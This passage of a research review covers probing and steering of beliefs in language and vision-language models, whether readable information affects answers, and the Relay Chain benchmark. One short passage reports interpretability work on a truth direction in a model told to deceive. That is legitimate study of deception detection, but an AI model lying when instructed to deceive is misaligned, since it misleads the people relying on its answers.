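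An *axis* is one kind of question about an agent, such as what it believes or what it will do. In a *same-axis* intervention, researchers change the model's representation on one axis and measure its answer on that axis, while in a *cross-axis* intervention they measure its answer on a different one. If a direction captures Noor's belief, and the model uses that belief to predict her behaviour, steering along that direction should also change its predictions.

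In Zhu and colleagues' main results, steering along the row-4 direction raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on questions about actions from 30 to 41 percent. This is a same-axis result, not a case of a belief direction changing an answer about action, because the researchers had fitted new probes for the action questions on stories paired with statements about what the protagonist does next.

In a cross-axis test, reported separately, directions fitted on belief statements raised Mistral's false-belief accuracy on action questions from 30 to 40 percent, almost as much as directions fitted on actions did. Accuracy for the other model, DeepSeek-7B, rose from 48 to 57 percent.

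| Model and question | Direction fitted on | True belief | False belief | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, belief | No steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, belief | Belief statements | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| Mistral, action | No steering | 92% | 30% | 26% |
| Mistral, action | Action statements | 88% | 41% | 31% |
| Mistral, action | Belief statements | 90% | 40% | 33% |
| DeepSeek, belief | No steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
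| DeepSeek, belief | Belief statements | 63% | 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek, action | No steering | 77% | 48% | 31% |
| DeepSeek, action | Action statements | 75% | 60% | 39% |
| DeepSeek, action | Belief statements | 75% | 57% | 37% |

The cross-axis gains are modest. Averaged over both versions, accuracy on action questions rose by 4 points for Mistral and 3.5 for DeepSeek. In the same experiment, steering along a random direction lowered DeepSeek's false-belief accuracy by 6 points, which gives some idea of how much accuracy can vary by chance.

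Bortoletto and colleagues found larger effects with a simpler method that needs no probes. They subtracted the activations for a story with the wrong completion from those for the same story with the right one. They averaged these differences over many stories to get one vector per layer, and added the vectors to the model's activations while it answered. They computed the vectors on belief questions only and applied them to other questions. On action questions, Llama-2-13B-chat's accuracy rose from 51 to 71 percent in false-belief stories and from 78 to 80 percent in true-belief stories. Llama-2-70B's rose from 52 to 80 percent and from 93 to 94 percent. A general preference for outdated beliefs can't explain gains of this size, since it would have lowered accuracy in the true-belief stories.

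Some research before 2026 therefore steered beliefs across more than one axis. Both studies took directions from belief questions and used them to change answers about actions. However, both used text-only models, and the action questions were about predicting what a character would do. The models were not asked to recommend an action or to take one themselves.

### Video and images

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, brought probing and steering to VLMs. They built GridToM, a dataset of 1,296 short captioned videos of two agents in a grid with three rooms. The white agent enters the red room while the yellow agent watches. The yellow agent then goes into the green room and either leaves the door open or closes it, and the white agent moves to the purple room. The model has to identify which room the yellow agent believes the white agent is in. The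 correct answer is purple if the door is open and red if it is closed.

The researchers tested models on 500 pairs of videos that differ in this way. With video and captions, GPT-4o was right on 100 percent of the false-belief items but only 6.2 percent of the true-belief items. It answered "red" almost every time, although, according to the caption, the yellow agent can see everything outside when its door is open. Llama-3.3-70B, given only the captions, scored 100 and 0 percent. People scored 99.9 percent on both kinds. GPT-4o would have had a perfect score on a benchmark containing only false beliefs. Li and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on patterns learned from well-known false-belief tests.

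Mistral made the opposite error on BigToM, attributing too much knowledge to the protagonist. In both cases, a strong preference for one answer hides whatever the model may represent about the agent's view.

Li and colleagues probed and steered two smaller models. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, a 7-billion-parameter model built for video, initially got both members of a pair right in only 0.8 percent of cases, or 4 of the 500 pairs. Steering raised this to 22.0 percent, or 110 pairs. This is still below the 25 percent expected from guessing, but the steered model was not guessing. Combining the reported figures shows how its answers changed:

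| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8% | 94.4% | 4.8% |
| Steering | 22.0% | 71.4% | 6.6% |

Getting exactly one right normally means giving the same answer in both videos. Before steering, the model almost always gave the same answer. Afterwards, it gave different answers more often, and when it did, both were usually right. As with Mistral, this suggests that the model had some information about the difference between the two videos that it wasn't using. That information might concern the yellow agent's view or only the state of a door.

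The results for Qwen2-VL-7B are less clear. The paper reports that, after steering, the model answered 60.4 percent of true-belief items and 97.4 percent of false-belief items correctly. A model with these scores must get both items right in at least 57.8 percent of pairs, but the paper reports 31.2 percent, so at least one of the three figures must be wrong.

Some of the probes may also have learned to detect something other than belief. For the open-door videos, Li and colleagues contrasted right and wrong statements about the yellow agent's belief. For the closed-door videos, the positive examples were recordings from the yellow agent's perspective, with everything beyond the closed door masked, and the negative examples were recordings of the whole scene. A probe could tell these recordings apart by detecting the mask, without representing anyone's belief. Steering towards the onlooker's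 perspective had less effect than steering towards the protagonist's, but the main results don't include steering in a random direction for comparison.

LLaVA-NeXT-Video correctly answered only 37.4 percent of simple questions about the colours of the agents and the rooms they entered, so some of its errors probably had nothing to do with beliefs. A model that can't identify where the white agent went can't infer what the yellow agent believes about the white agent's location.

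In later work from the same group, *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called VisionToM and tested it on EgoToM, which uses real videos from head-mounted cameras. The model gets no captions and has to choose the best description of the camera wearer's goal, belief or next action. VisionToM steers the model with a visual vector and a reasoning correction at the same time. The vector comes from comparing activations for clean frames with activations for frames altered to mislead the model. The correction comes from small networks that learn to move an attention head's activations from those for a wrong answer towards those for the right one.

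| Model | Steering | Belief | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | None | 38.9% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | VisionToM | 45.3% | 29.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | Random direction | 39.2% | 25.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | VisionToM reversed | 20.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | None | 43.6% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | VisionToM | 59.8% | 57.3% |

This experiment is better controlled than GridToM because it includes random and reversed directions. The smaller model's gain on beliefs was about 15 of some 235 test questions, all of it due to the reasoning correction. The gains for the 72-billion-parameter model are too large to dismiss as noise.

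Liu and colleagues fitted a separate reasoning correction for each kind of question, so their experiment can't show whether changing a belief affects an action. They found that the representations involved in reasoning differed between questions about goals, beliefs and actions, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found very similar directions for beliefs and actions in text models. If these directions are less similar in VLMs, steering along a belief direction may have less effect on their answers about actions. Neither GridToM nor VisionToM tested this.

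VisionToM also provides little evidence about *partners'* beliefs. In one example, someone is assembling a computer, and the right answer is that the person believes it needs more components. The model can choose this answer by judging whether the computer needs more components, without separating the person's view from its own.

### A held belief or a true statement?

This last difficulty affects all four studies to some degree. Their probes learn to separate statements that match a belief from statements that don't. Such a probe may detect the model's representation of the belief, or its judgement that a statement is correct.

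If Noor sees the swap, the statement about almond milk matches both her belief and the facts. A probe trained only on such stories could learn to detect whether the statement is true, without using any information about what Noor believes. If she doesn't see the swap, the label for her belief is the opposite of the label for the facts, so a probe trained only on those stories could detect whether the statement is true and reverse the answer. Zhu and colleagues used both kinds of story, which rules out these simple shortcuts for predicting the protagonist's label.

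Their row-4 direction is harder to interpret. Row 4 differs from row 1 both because the statement is false and because Noor didn't see the swap. A joint probe can sort all four rows using these two facts, so its direction may combine "false" with "not seen". Steering towards "not seen" should make the model answer that Noor believes the milk is oat milk, and that would count as using a belief. Steering towards "false" would also make the model pick oat milk, because it is the false option.

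The evidence is mixed on whether the row-4 direction does more than pull models towards false options. On belief questions, steering Mistral away from "matches the facts" produced about half of the row-4 direction's effect, so a general pull towards false options may explain much of the gain. On action questions, the same steering barely changed Mistral's accuracy (30 to 29 percent), while the row-4 direction raised it to 41 percent, which suggests something more specific than falsehood. But in DeepSeek, steering away from the facts achieved most of the gain on action questions.

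Zhu and colleagues also traced which words in a story most affected the model's position along the row-4 direction. These included words describing the protagonist's desire, the event, and whether the protagonist noticed it. The stories in this test had no statement attached, so the direction must depend on more than whether a statement is correct. But the analysis measured only how strongly each word affected the position, not whether the word moved it the right way.

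Bortoletto and colleagues' vectors may encode which answer to the question is right, rather than what a character believes. The right completion is factually false in the false-belief stories, so a pure truth signal should largely cancel out when true-belief and false-belief stories contribute equally, but a signal for the right answer would not. The vectors also improved accuracy on control stories in which the unseen event changes nothing, such as a musician starting to play. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that steering does no harm elsewhere, but one would also expect it if the vectors simply help models pick right answers about stories.

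Even a probe that perfectly identifies statements matching Noor's belief changes its label from "match" to "no match" when the statement changes from oat to almond, although her belief stays the same. Steering along the probe's direction would make whatever statement the model is considering look more like a match. It would not change the encoded belief from oat milk to almond milk, which is the change needed to test whether the model uses the belief. Majumdar and colleagues' probes also rely on statements about the protagonist, so they have a version of the same problem.

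A researcher could check what a probe tracks by training it to separate row 1 from row 3, where the statement is about almond milk and the only difference is whether Noor saw the swap, and then testing it on rows 2 and 4, where the statement is about oat milk. The probe should still work if it tracks whether Noor saw the swap, but if it tracks whether the statement matches her belief, it should get rows 2 and 4 backwards, because the statement now matches her belief only when she didn't see the swap. The stories would also need varied wording, because in BigToM a probe could pass just by detecting the words "does not see".

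## Evidence from other tasks that readable information may have no effect

A probe that predicted perfectly whether Noor saw the swap would show that the model encodes this fact, but not that the model uses it. This difference is hard to study in stories about beliefs, because it is often unclear what a probe has found. It is easier to study in tasks such as counting squares, where researchers control every patch of the image and know the right answer. None of the studies below involves beliefs about other agents, but they show how readable information can fail to affect an answer, and how easily an experiment can wrongly suggest that a model does or doesn't use it.

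### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. Such a network cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a token, and reads its answer from an extra summary token at the end. Theirs had 12 layers and counted one to ten objects without error.

The researchers used activation patching, copying an activation from a run on one image into a run on another. One image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A. Copying A's activation from the middle layers of the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although A looked the same in both images. Yet linear probes on object tokens in these layers recovered little about the count. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90 percent accuracy, but copying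 their activations did not change the answer. Huang and Chang report the same pattern across 20 pairs of images.

The final-layer result occurs because the network reads its answer from the summary token, so nothing in an object token can affect the answer after the last transfer between tokens. The network clearly uses the count, since it always answers correctly, but it doesn't use the copies in those object tokens.

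The middle-layer result suggests that a probe can fail even when the activation contains information that affects the answer. Copying the rectangle's activation from an image with three objects into one with only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The rectangle's token probably held partial evidence about the count, which a probe trained to predict the exact number would mostly miss.

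### Corrupting the places where probes succeed

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, tested the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. Probes could decode an arrow's direction better than chance, but the model's own answers were right only 53.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

To test whether the model used the information that probes could read, the researchers replaced the activation at every image position where a probe beat chance with an average one, and did the same at an equal number of random positions as a control. At the language model's first layer, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy by 52.0 points more than the random one on questions about a node's shape, and by 28.8 points more on questions about an arrow's colour. At layer 35, near the end, the difference was zero for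 both, although probes could still read this information from the image positions. By then, the model had presumably moved the information needed for the answer to the question's tokens.

For arrow direction, the difference stayed between −0.6 and +1.8 points at all six layers tested. This may mean that the model has the information but doesn't use it, or only that, as Yoshida and colleagues point out, a model that is already close to guessing has almost no accuracy to lose. The intervention is therefore uninformative when a model performs near chance, which is when an answer would be most useful.

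The results for questions about whether an arrow exists are harder to explain. The model answered 81.2 percent of these correctly, so its accuracy had plenty of room to fall, but accuracy under targeted replacement was never more than 2.5 points lower than under random replacement. The model must use some information to answer correctly, so either the probes picked out the wrong positions or the random positions mattered about as much as the targeted ones.

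The large drops are also ambiguous, because replacing a whole activation removes everything at that position, including the letter that identifies the node. The model might then fail to report node A's shape because it can no longer find node A.

### Removing one direction

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a more precise test, which removes only the information a probe can read and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Let *z* be an activation and *u* a direction of length 1. Then *u* · *z* is the position of *z* along *u*, and removing the direction gives:

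*z*′ = *z* − (*u* · *z*)*u*

Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (2, 1) when the lever-holder saw the crossing and (1, −2) when it did not. The positions of these activations along *u* are 2 and −1. Removing the component along *u* changes the activations to (0.8, −0.6) and (1.6, −1.2). Both are now at position 0 along *u*, so a probe that reads along *u* gives the same output for both.

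The amount subtracted has to depend on the activation. Subtracting 2*u* from both points would put them at 0 and −3 along *u*, still 3 apart, which would be steering, not removal. The direction must also have length 1. With (3, 4) in place of (0.6, 0.8), the formula turns (2, 1) into (−28, −39), which would probably wreck any model's output.

Even correct removal can leave information behind. The points (0.8, −0.6) and (1.6, −1.2) still differ, so a new probe could separate them. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe after each removal, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Repeated removal can remove too much, however. In the two-dimensional example, a second removal turns every activation into (0, 0).

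An alternative method, called mean projection, removes the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Here that difference is (1, 3). Scaling it to length 1 and then removing it sends both points to (1.5, −0.5) in a single step. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared mean projection with the original method in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*.

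Both studies used BERT, a text model that predicts words and normally scores about 94 percent on this task. The table gives its accuracy after removing the directions that encode a grammatical property, and after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Method and study | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | Repeated probes, Elazar and colleagues | 94.2% | 93.8% |
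| Broad part of speech | Repeated probes, Elazar and colleagues | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Broad part of speech | Mean projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| Detailed part of speech | Repeated probes, Elazar and colleagues | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Detailed part of speech | Repeated probes, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed part of speech | Mean projection, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 65.4% | 93.9% |

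Elazar and colleagues found that probes could identify the start of a phrase from BERT's representations with 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with 59.3 percent for always guessing the most common label, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Across six properties, they found almost no correlation between how well probes could read a property and how much removing it affected performance. They suggest that BERT may already have used the phrase information in earlier layers.

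BERT seems to use parts of speech, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the original procedure, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of three properties, so there was no evidence that those two mattered. Mean projection removed far fewer directions and gave a clear result for all three. Accuracy also returned to about 97 percent when they supplied the missing labels, so their loss probably caused most of the damage.

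### Which part of a direction matters

A probe's direction can mix components that the model uses with others it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that separates true from false statements in the text model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When the model was told to deceive and had to answer "True" or "False", removing the whole direction changed 18.1 percent of its answers.

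The researchers broke the direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. They ranked 16,384 features twice, first by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and then by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 2 features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings, and 22 in the top 200.

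Removing a group of 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 percent of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing 16 random features changed 1 percent. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout.

The researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so these would be expected to have more effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 16 features with the highest sensitivity changed only 5.4 percent of answers. Another group, selected for its contribution to the probe's output after accounting for how active each feature was, changed 17.6 percent. The probe therefore contained good evidence about what the model uses, but the size of a feature's weight in the probe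 was a poor indicator of whether the model used that feature.

### Directions that read well and steer badly

In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight text-only language models numerical descriptions of technical sketches and asked how two elements were related, for example whether they were parallel. Guessing would score about 0.125 and perfect answers would score 1. Linear probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, while the models' own answers scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "coincident" 99.8 percent of the time.

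This comparison favours the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples while the models were given none. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on 400 examples, those models' scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use information they already had when answering, or it may have given them new information.

Steering these three models from "no constraint" towards "parallel" did not work. At the highest strength, it changed between 0 and 7.0 percent of answers to "parallel", compared with 0.5 to 8.2 percent for random directions. In a patching experiment, the researchers corrupted one element of a sketch with noise, then restored its original activation at layer 4. This recovered 75 to 84 percent of the probe's predictions that the noise had changed, but it doesn't show that the information affects the model's answers.

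Liang and colleagues also probed untrained copies of each model, with random weights. Probes for whether a sketch as a whole had too few constraints, too many or the right number scored 0.68 to 0.69 on these copies and only 0.72 to 0.74 on the trained models. Most of the information a probe finds may therefore come from the input, which even an untrained network can pass along.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six text-only Pythia models at eight points in their training. By step 1,000, probes could read the variable that determined the right answer almost perfectly. The scores that the largest model gave to possible answers were close to uninformative then, and became reliable only at the end of training. Compared with steering along random directions, steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage. It made answers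 worse in four early cases and better in one. Chance alone would produce about two detectable effects in 48 tests at the study's significance threshold.

Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it has a causal effect. The study did not include untrained models for comparison, so the early probe success may reflect something obvious in the prompts. Steering also never had a reliable effect, so there is little support for the claim that readability comes first.

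The size of the edits is another problem. Xun always added a direction of length 1, but the typical extent of the largest model's activations along that direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. The edit was therefore about 26 times the typical extent at first and less than half of it at the end. In the two largest models, random edits typically moved the answer's score by about 0.03, more than the probe's direction did in any model (at most 0.016). Xun reports that other edit strengths made no difference, which makes edit size less of a concern, but these tests could easily have missed a small effect.

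### How a null result can mislead

An intervention may have no effect because it is in the wrong place. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, steered ten VLMs along directions that encode which quarter of an image an object is in. Steering at the word naming the object had almost no effect in the early layers of any model, but it changed answers in later layers of all ten. The largest effect was in Janus-Pro-7B, where steering at layer 12 produced the intended answer 32.5 percentage points more often than steering in a random direction did.

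Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the effect of steering at the object's word to nearly zero in eight of the models. In one of these, InternVL3-8B, steering there didn't change the chosen answer, but it raised the intended answer's score by 0.42 more than a random direction did. Steering at the last token of the prompt did change this model's answers. A researcher who steered only at the object's word with this prompt and counted only final answers would have wrongly concluded that the information had no effect.

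A model may also hold two copies of the same information. If later layers use whichever copy is larger, removing either one alone changes nothing. Networks can also rebuild removed information. After Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers still came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. Intervening in several layers at once is one way to check for such effects. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with three neighbouring layers of Qwen3-VL-4B and found the same pattern as with single layers, so its results were not explained by information being spread across neighbouring layers.

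Linear removal also misses information that is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose an activation is 0 when the lever-holder saw the crossing, and either −1 or 1, equally often, when it did not. The average is 0 in both cases, so mean projection removes nothing, but a later layer could still distinguish them by the activation's absolute value.

Some experiments would find no effect even if the model used the information. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, tested three VLMs on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In 68 to 91 percent of the models' errors, the right answer was the top prediction in at least one middle layer when Zhang decoded that layer as if it were the last. Replacing the activations in these layers with activations from other questions almost never corrected the answer (0 of 50, 0 of 44 and at most 1 of 50 attempts). But the replacements came only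 from questions with the opposite right answer. For example, if a picture contains a dog and the model wrongly answers "no", the new activation comes from a question where "no" is correct. A model that used this activation should still answer "no", so the result can't show that the information is unused.

It is also doubtful that the middle layers encoded the right answer. They favoured "yes" in at least 95 percent of cases where the model wrongly answered "no", but "no" in fewer than 5 percent of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Layers that favour "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce the same figures.

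### How an effect can mislead

A large enough change damages a model, whatever it targets. When Elazar and colleagues removed 738 random directions from BERT, its accuracy fell from 94 to 12 percent. Comparing a chosen direction with random ones guards against mistaking such damage for evidence that the model uses the information in that direction, but some problems remain.

Pushing an activation far along a direction can produce values that never occur naturally. Suppose a later layer responds only when the value along some direction exceeds 5, and natural values lie between −1 and 1. Pushing the value to 10 would change the answer, even though the model never normally uses that direction. Patching is less likely to cause this problem because the new activation comes from a real run, but that activation may still not fit the rest of the network's state.

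A direction may also change the answer for a reason unrelated to what it is supposed to represent. Tiwari and colleagues looked more closely at 800 statements and found that 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False". Removing evidence that a statement is true should have this effect, but a general push towards "False" would produce much the same result, especially as most answers were "True" to begin with.

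Even when steering changes a model's next-token scores, it may not change the model's behaviour. Wang and Xu prompted Janus-Pro-7B to describe where it saw the object. Steering made the intended option score highest more often, and the increase was 40.3 percentage points larger than with a random direction. But when they let the model write full answers, steering did not change its accuracy.

### What follows for beliefs

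The counting and grammar results show that a probe can accurately read information that has no effect at the place tested, so a successful belief probe gives little reason to assume that the belief affects the action.

A wrong action does not prove that a readable belief went unused, either. In the clearest null results, the model had probably used the information elsewhere. The vision transformer always counted correctly, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Where models did give wrong answers, the interventions were too weak or too poorly matched to the question to show whether the models had used the information. None of these studies clearly shows a model failing because it did not use information that it had in the right place.

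Most of them also lack a positive control, which would show that the same edit changes some other answer that depends on the information. For the lever-holder, the edit would change the model's answer to "did it see the traveller pass?" but not its answer to "should it let go?" That would be better evidence of an unused belief than a null result alone, although changing the question might also change where the model stores the information.

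## Relay Chain: a task in which the right action depends on what an agent saw

To compare the two answers, researchers need to ask the same model both questions in scenarios where what an agent saw determines what it should do. Majumdar and colleagues built Relay Chain for this purpose and published it in August 2026. The lever-and-gate examples so far are simplified versions of it.

### The scenarios

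The full maze is a grid of 11 by 11 cells with two gates and a goal. Two lever-operators each hold the lever for one gate, and a traveller has to pass through both gates to reach the goal. Any of the three can be the protagonist. Each scenario is a scripted run of 16 to 32 steps, from which the model sees 4 to 8 frames. These show the start, each operator taking its lever, the traveller reaching the goal, and points in between. The format comes from GridToM, whose questions cover what agents believe but not what they should do.

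Agents can see up to five cells away. A program generates each scenario in a true-belief layout and a false-belief layout. When the protagonist is an operator, the lever is at most five horizontal and vertical steps from the gate in the true-belief layout and further away in the false-belief layout. When the protagonist is a traveller, they stand either within view of the gate ahead or out of view of it. The 444 scenarios give 888 cases for each question.

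The event that matters takes place in 300 scenarios, 100 for each protagonist. The other 144 are counter scenarios, with 44 for the first operator and 50 each for the second operator and the traveller. They use the same two layouts but leave the event out, so the traveller stops three cells short of the operator's gate or, if the traveller is the protagonist, its gate never opens.

The paper describes the levers inconsistently. It says the gate stays shut in counter scenarios because an operator never releases its lever, but in its prompts, releasing the lever shuts the gate. The labels below follow the prompts.

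The distance between lever and gate defines the two layouts, so a model could use it as a shortcut. It is also unclear whether the standard prompt mentions the five-cell limit, as several of the alternative prompts do. If neither the prompt nor shading in the frames shows this limit, a model couldn't know that an operator six cells from the gate sees nothing there.

### Three questions about the protagonist

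For an operator, the event is the traveller crossing the gate. For the traveller, it is a partner working the lever. Majumdar and colleagues ask one yes-or-no question on each axis:

- *Belief:* does the protagonist see the event?
- *Knowledge:* does the protagonist have enough perceptual access to determine whether the event occurred?
- *Intent:* should the protagonist take the cooperative action now? This means letting go for an operator and continuing for the traveller.

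The layout and the event together fix the right answers:

| Question | Event, in view | Event, out of view | No event, in view | No event, out of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes | No | No | No |
| Knowledge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Intent | Yes | No | No | No |

The belief and intent rows are identical. A model that answered the belief question perfectly could get every action right by repeating its answers.

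The belief question tests only what psychologists call Level 1 perspective-taking, judging whether someone can see something. Level 2 is judging how a scene looks from that person's position. Adults make Level 1 judgements quickly, but VLMs can get them wrong. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a room from above, with an arrow marking a person's line of sight, and asked whether the person could see a symbol on the floor. OpenAI's o3 was right 75 to 79 percent of the time and GPT-4o 67 to 78 percent, depending on the person's orientation.

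In Relay Chain, the VLM recommends an action for the protagonist and has no partner of its own. The task includes no questions about what one agent thinks another believes.

### What simple strategies would score

Majumdar and colleagues call a model's accuracies in the four columns above, in that order, its four-tuple signature. The intent labels determine what any simple strategy would score. For example, models A and B, which always recommended holding, would score 0/100/100/100. The last two columns below combine scenarios with and without the event, for the first operator.

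| Strategy on the intent question | Signature | All true-belief cases | All false-belief cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0/100/100/100 | 30.6% | 100% |
| Always "yes" | 100/0/0/0 | 69.4% | 0% |
| "Yes" if the event happened, whoever saw it | 100/0/100/100 | 100% | 30.6% |
| "Yes" if the lever is near the gate | 100/100/0/100 | 69.4% | 100% |
| "Yes" if the protagonist saw the event | 100/100/100/100 | 100% | 100% |

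The first operator has 144 true-belief cases, 44 of them without the event. A model that always says "no", and so never recommends letting go, gets those 44 right and the other 100 wrong, for a score of 30.6 percent. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger model that Majumdar and colleagues tested separately, scored exactly 30.6 and 100 percent, so its 30.6 percent need not indicate partial success.

Counter scenarios help distinguish strategies that would otherwise give the same answers. Without them, "always yes" would look the same as following the event, and following the lever's distance would look the same as following what the protagonist saw. Majumdar and colleagues say that these scenarios expose a model that always gives the safe answer, because that answer becomes wrong there, but their own labels mark it as correct in every counter scenario. Adding these scenarios therefore raises the overall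 accuracy of "always no" for the first operator from 50 to 65.3 percent.

Overall accuracy does not show these differences. Always answering "no" and following the event are each wrong in 100 of the 288 cases, so both score 65.3 percent. The models' overall scores on the intent question are nearly identical, at about 66 percent. The paper attributes this to a constant answer, but models that followed the event would have scored about the same.

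### What the models recommended

Majumdar and colleagues tested four open VLMs with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Without steering, the models had these signatures:

| Question | Model | First operator | Second operator | Traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Qwen2-VL | 0/100/100/100 | 0/100/100/100 | 53/47/100/100 |
| Intent | Gemma-4 | 0/100/100/100 | 0/100/100/100 | 100/0/100/100 |
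| Intent | LLaVA-NeXT | 0/100/100/100 | 0/100/100/100 | 53/47/100/100 |
| Intent | InternVL2.5 | 0/100/100/100 | 0/100/100/100 | 75/23/98/100 |
| Belief | Qwen2-VL | 100/0/100/100 | 100/50/100/100 | 100/0/100/100 |
| Belief | Gemma-4 | 100/0/100/100 | 69/52/100/100 | 100/4/100/100 |
| Belief | LLaVA-NeXT | 100/0/57/52 | 100/0/10/42 | 53/47/100/100 |
| Belief | InternVL2.5 | 84/0/95/100 | 75/4/100/100 | 100/0/94/98 |
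| Knowledge | Qwen2-VL | 100/100/48/100 | 100/69/72/100 | 53/100/44/98 |
| Knowledge | Gemma-4 | 100/100/59/100 | 100/100/58/100 | 0/100/44/100 |
| Knowledge | LLaVA-NeXT | 89/51/48/52 | 100/52/100/42 | 53/47/44/56 |
| Knowledge | InternVL2.5 | 99/89/0/93 | 98/87/0/92 | 2/100/0/100 |

All four models match "always no" for both operators, never recommending letting go even when the operator has watched the traveller pass. This probably doesn't reflect a general tendency to answer "no", because *VaPR* (2025) found that versions of LLaVA-v1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL said "yes" too often to yes-or-no questions about images.

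Gemma-4's traveller score of 100/0/100/100 exactly matches following the event. It recommended going in all 200 cases where the gate opened and waiting in all 100 where it did not. The paper describes the traveller's results as a constant answer too, "go", but a model that always said "go" would score 100/0/0/0. Gemma-4's score could reflect a constant "go" only if "go" were the right answer at a gate that never opens, and according to one of the paper's own prompts, a traveller who does this gets stuck.

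The other three models also responded to the event. InternVL2.5 recommended going in 75 to 77 percent of the cases where the gate opened and at most 2 percent of the others. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-NeXT did so in 53 percent of the cases where it opened and none of the others. So the paper's conclusion, that answers to the intent question depend on neither the event nor the protagonist's view, holds for the operators but not for the traveller. The traveller's answers depend on the event or something that comes with it, such as the gate's colour.

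Oddly, two different models scored 53/47, and LLaVA-NeXT did so on all three questions. The way the researchers presented the options may explain this. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no answer combines a judgement, a preference for one of the words and a preference for whichever option comes first. If the order of the options varied between scenarios, a preference for the first one could produce nearly even splits. The Relay Chain paper doesn't say whether the order varied.

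When a model sends the traveller through an open gate that the traveller can't see is open, it may be basing its advice on its own view. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a task where the model does have a partner. A partition hides the largest block on a table from a director, who tells the model to move "the largest block". The model should choose the largest block the director can see. After being asked about the director's view, Qwen3.8-27B chose the hidden block in 334 cases, and in 318 of them it wrote in its reasoning that the director couldn't see that block.

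This doesn't explain the answers about operators. The model can see that the traveller has passed the gate, so advice based on its own view would be to let go.

### What the models said about seeing and knowing

The models mostly failed the belief question when the event happened out of the protagonist's view, with accuracy of 4 percent or lower in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and protagonist. They answered whether the event had happened instead of whether the protagonist had seen it. These two questions have different answers only when the event happens unseen, so correct answers in other cases don't show that a model considered what the protagonist saw.

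Majumdar and colleagues say that every model followed the event on this question, but LLaVA-NeXT's scores for the second operator (100/0/10/42) are closer to "always yes".

Answers to the knowledge question are better evidence that some models can detect what an operator can see. In scenarios with the event, Gemma-4 said that both operators knew in every true-belief case and that neither knew in every false-belief case. Qwen2-VL did the same for the first operator. This result was not certain in advance, because Li and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL scored close to chance on GridToM when it had only video, with 52.2 percent on true beliefs and 48.6 percent on false ones.

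InternVL2.5's answers are the most informative, although the labels make them look worse than they are. It scored 0 percent when nothing happened in view because it answered that the operator didn't know, whereas under the labels, an operator who can see the area knows whether the event occurred. InternVL2.5 may have been answering whether the operator knew that the traveller had passed. The paper encourages this reading by also defining knowledge as being able to justify that the event happened. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because the operator may not be able to see the traveller, which stops three cells before the gate and could be up to eight cells from the lever.

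For the first operator, InternVL2.5 answered "yes" to the knowledge question in 99, 11, 0 and 7 percent of the cases in the four columns. The same answers to the intent question would have scored 99/89/100/93, but the model recommended holding every time. Its answers about knowledge therefore identify nearly all the cases in which letting go is right. Like model A, though, it may make this distinction only when asked.

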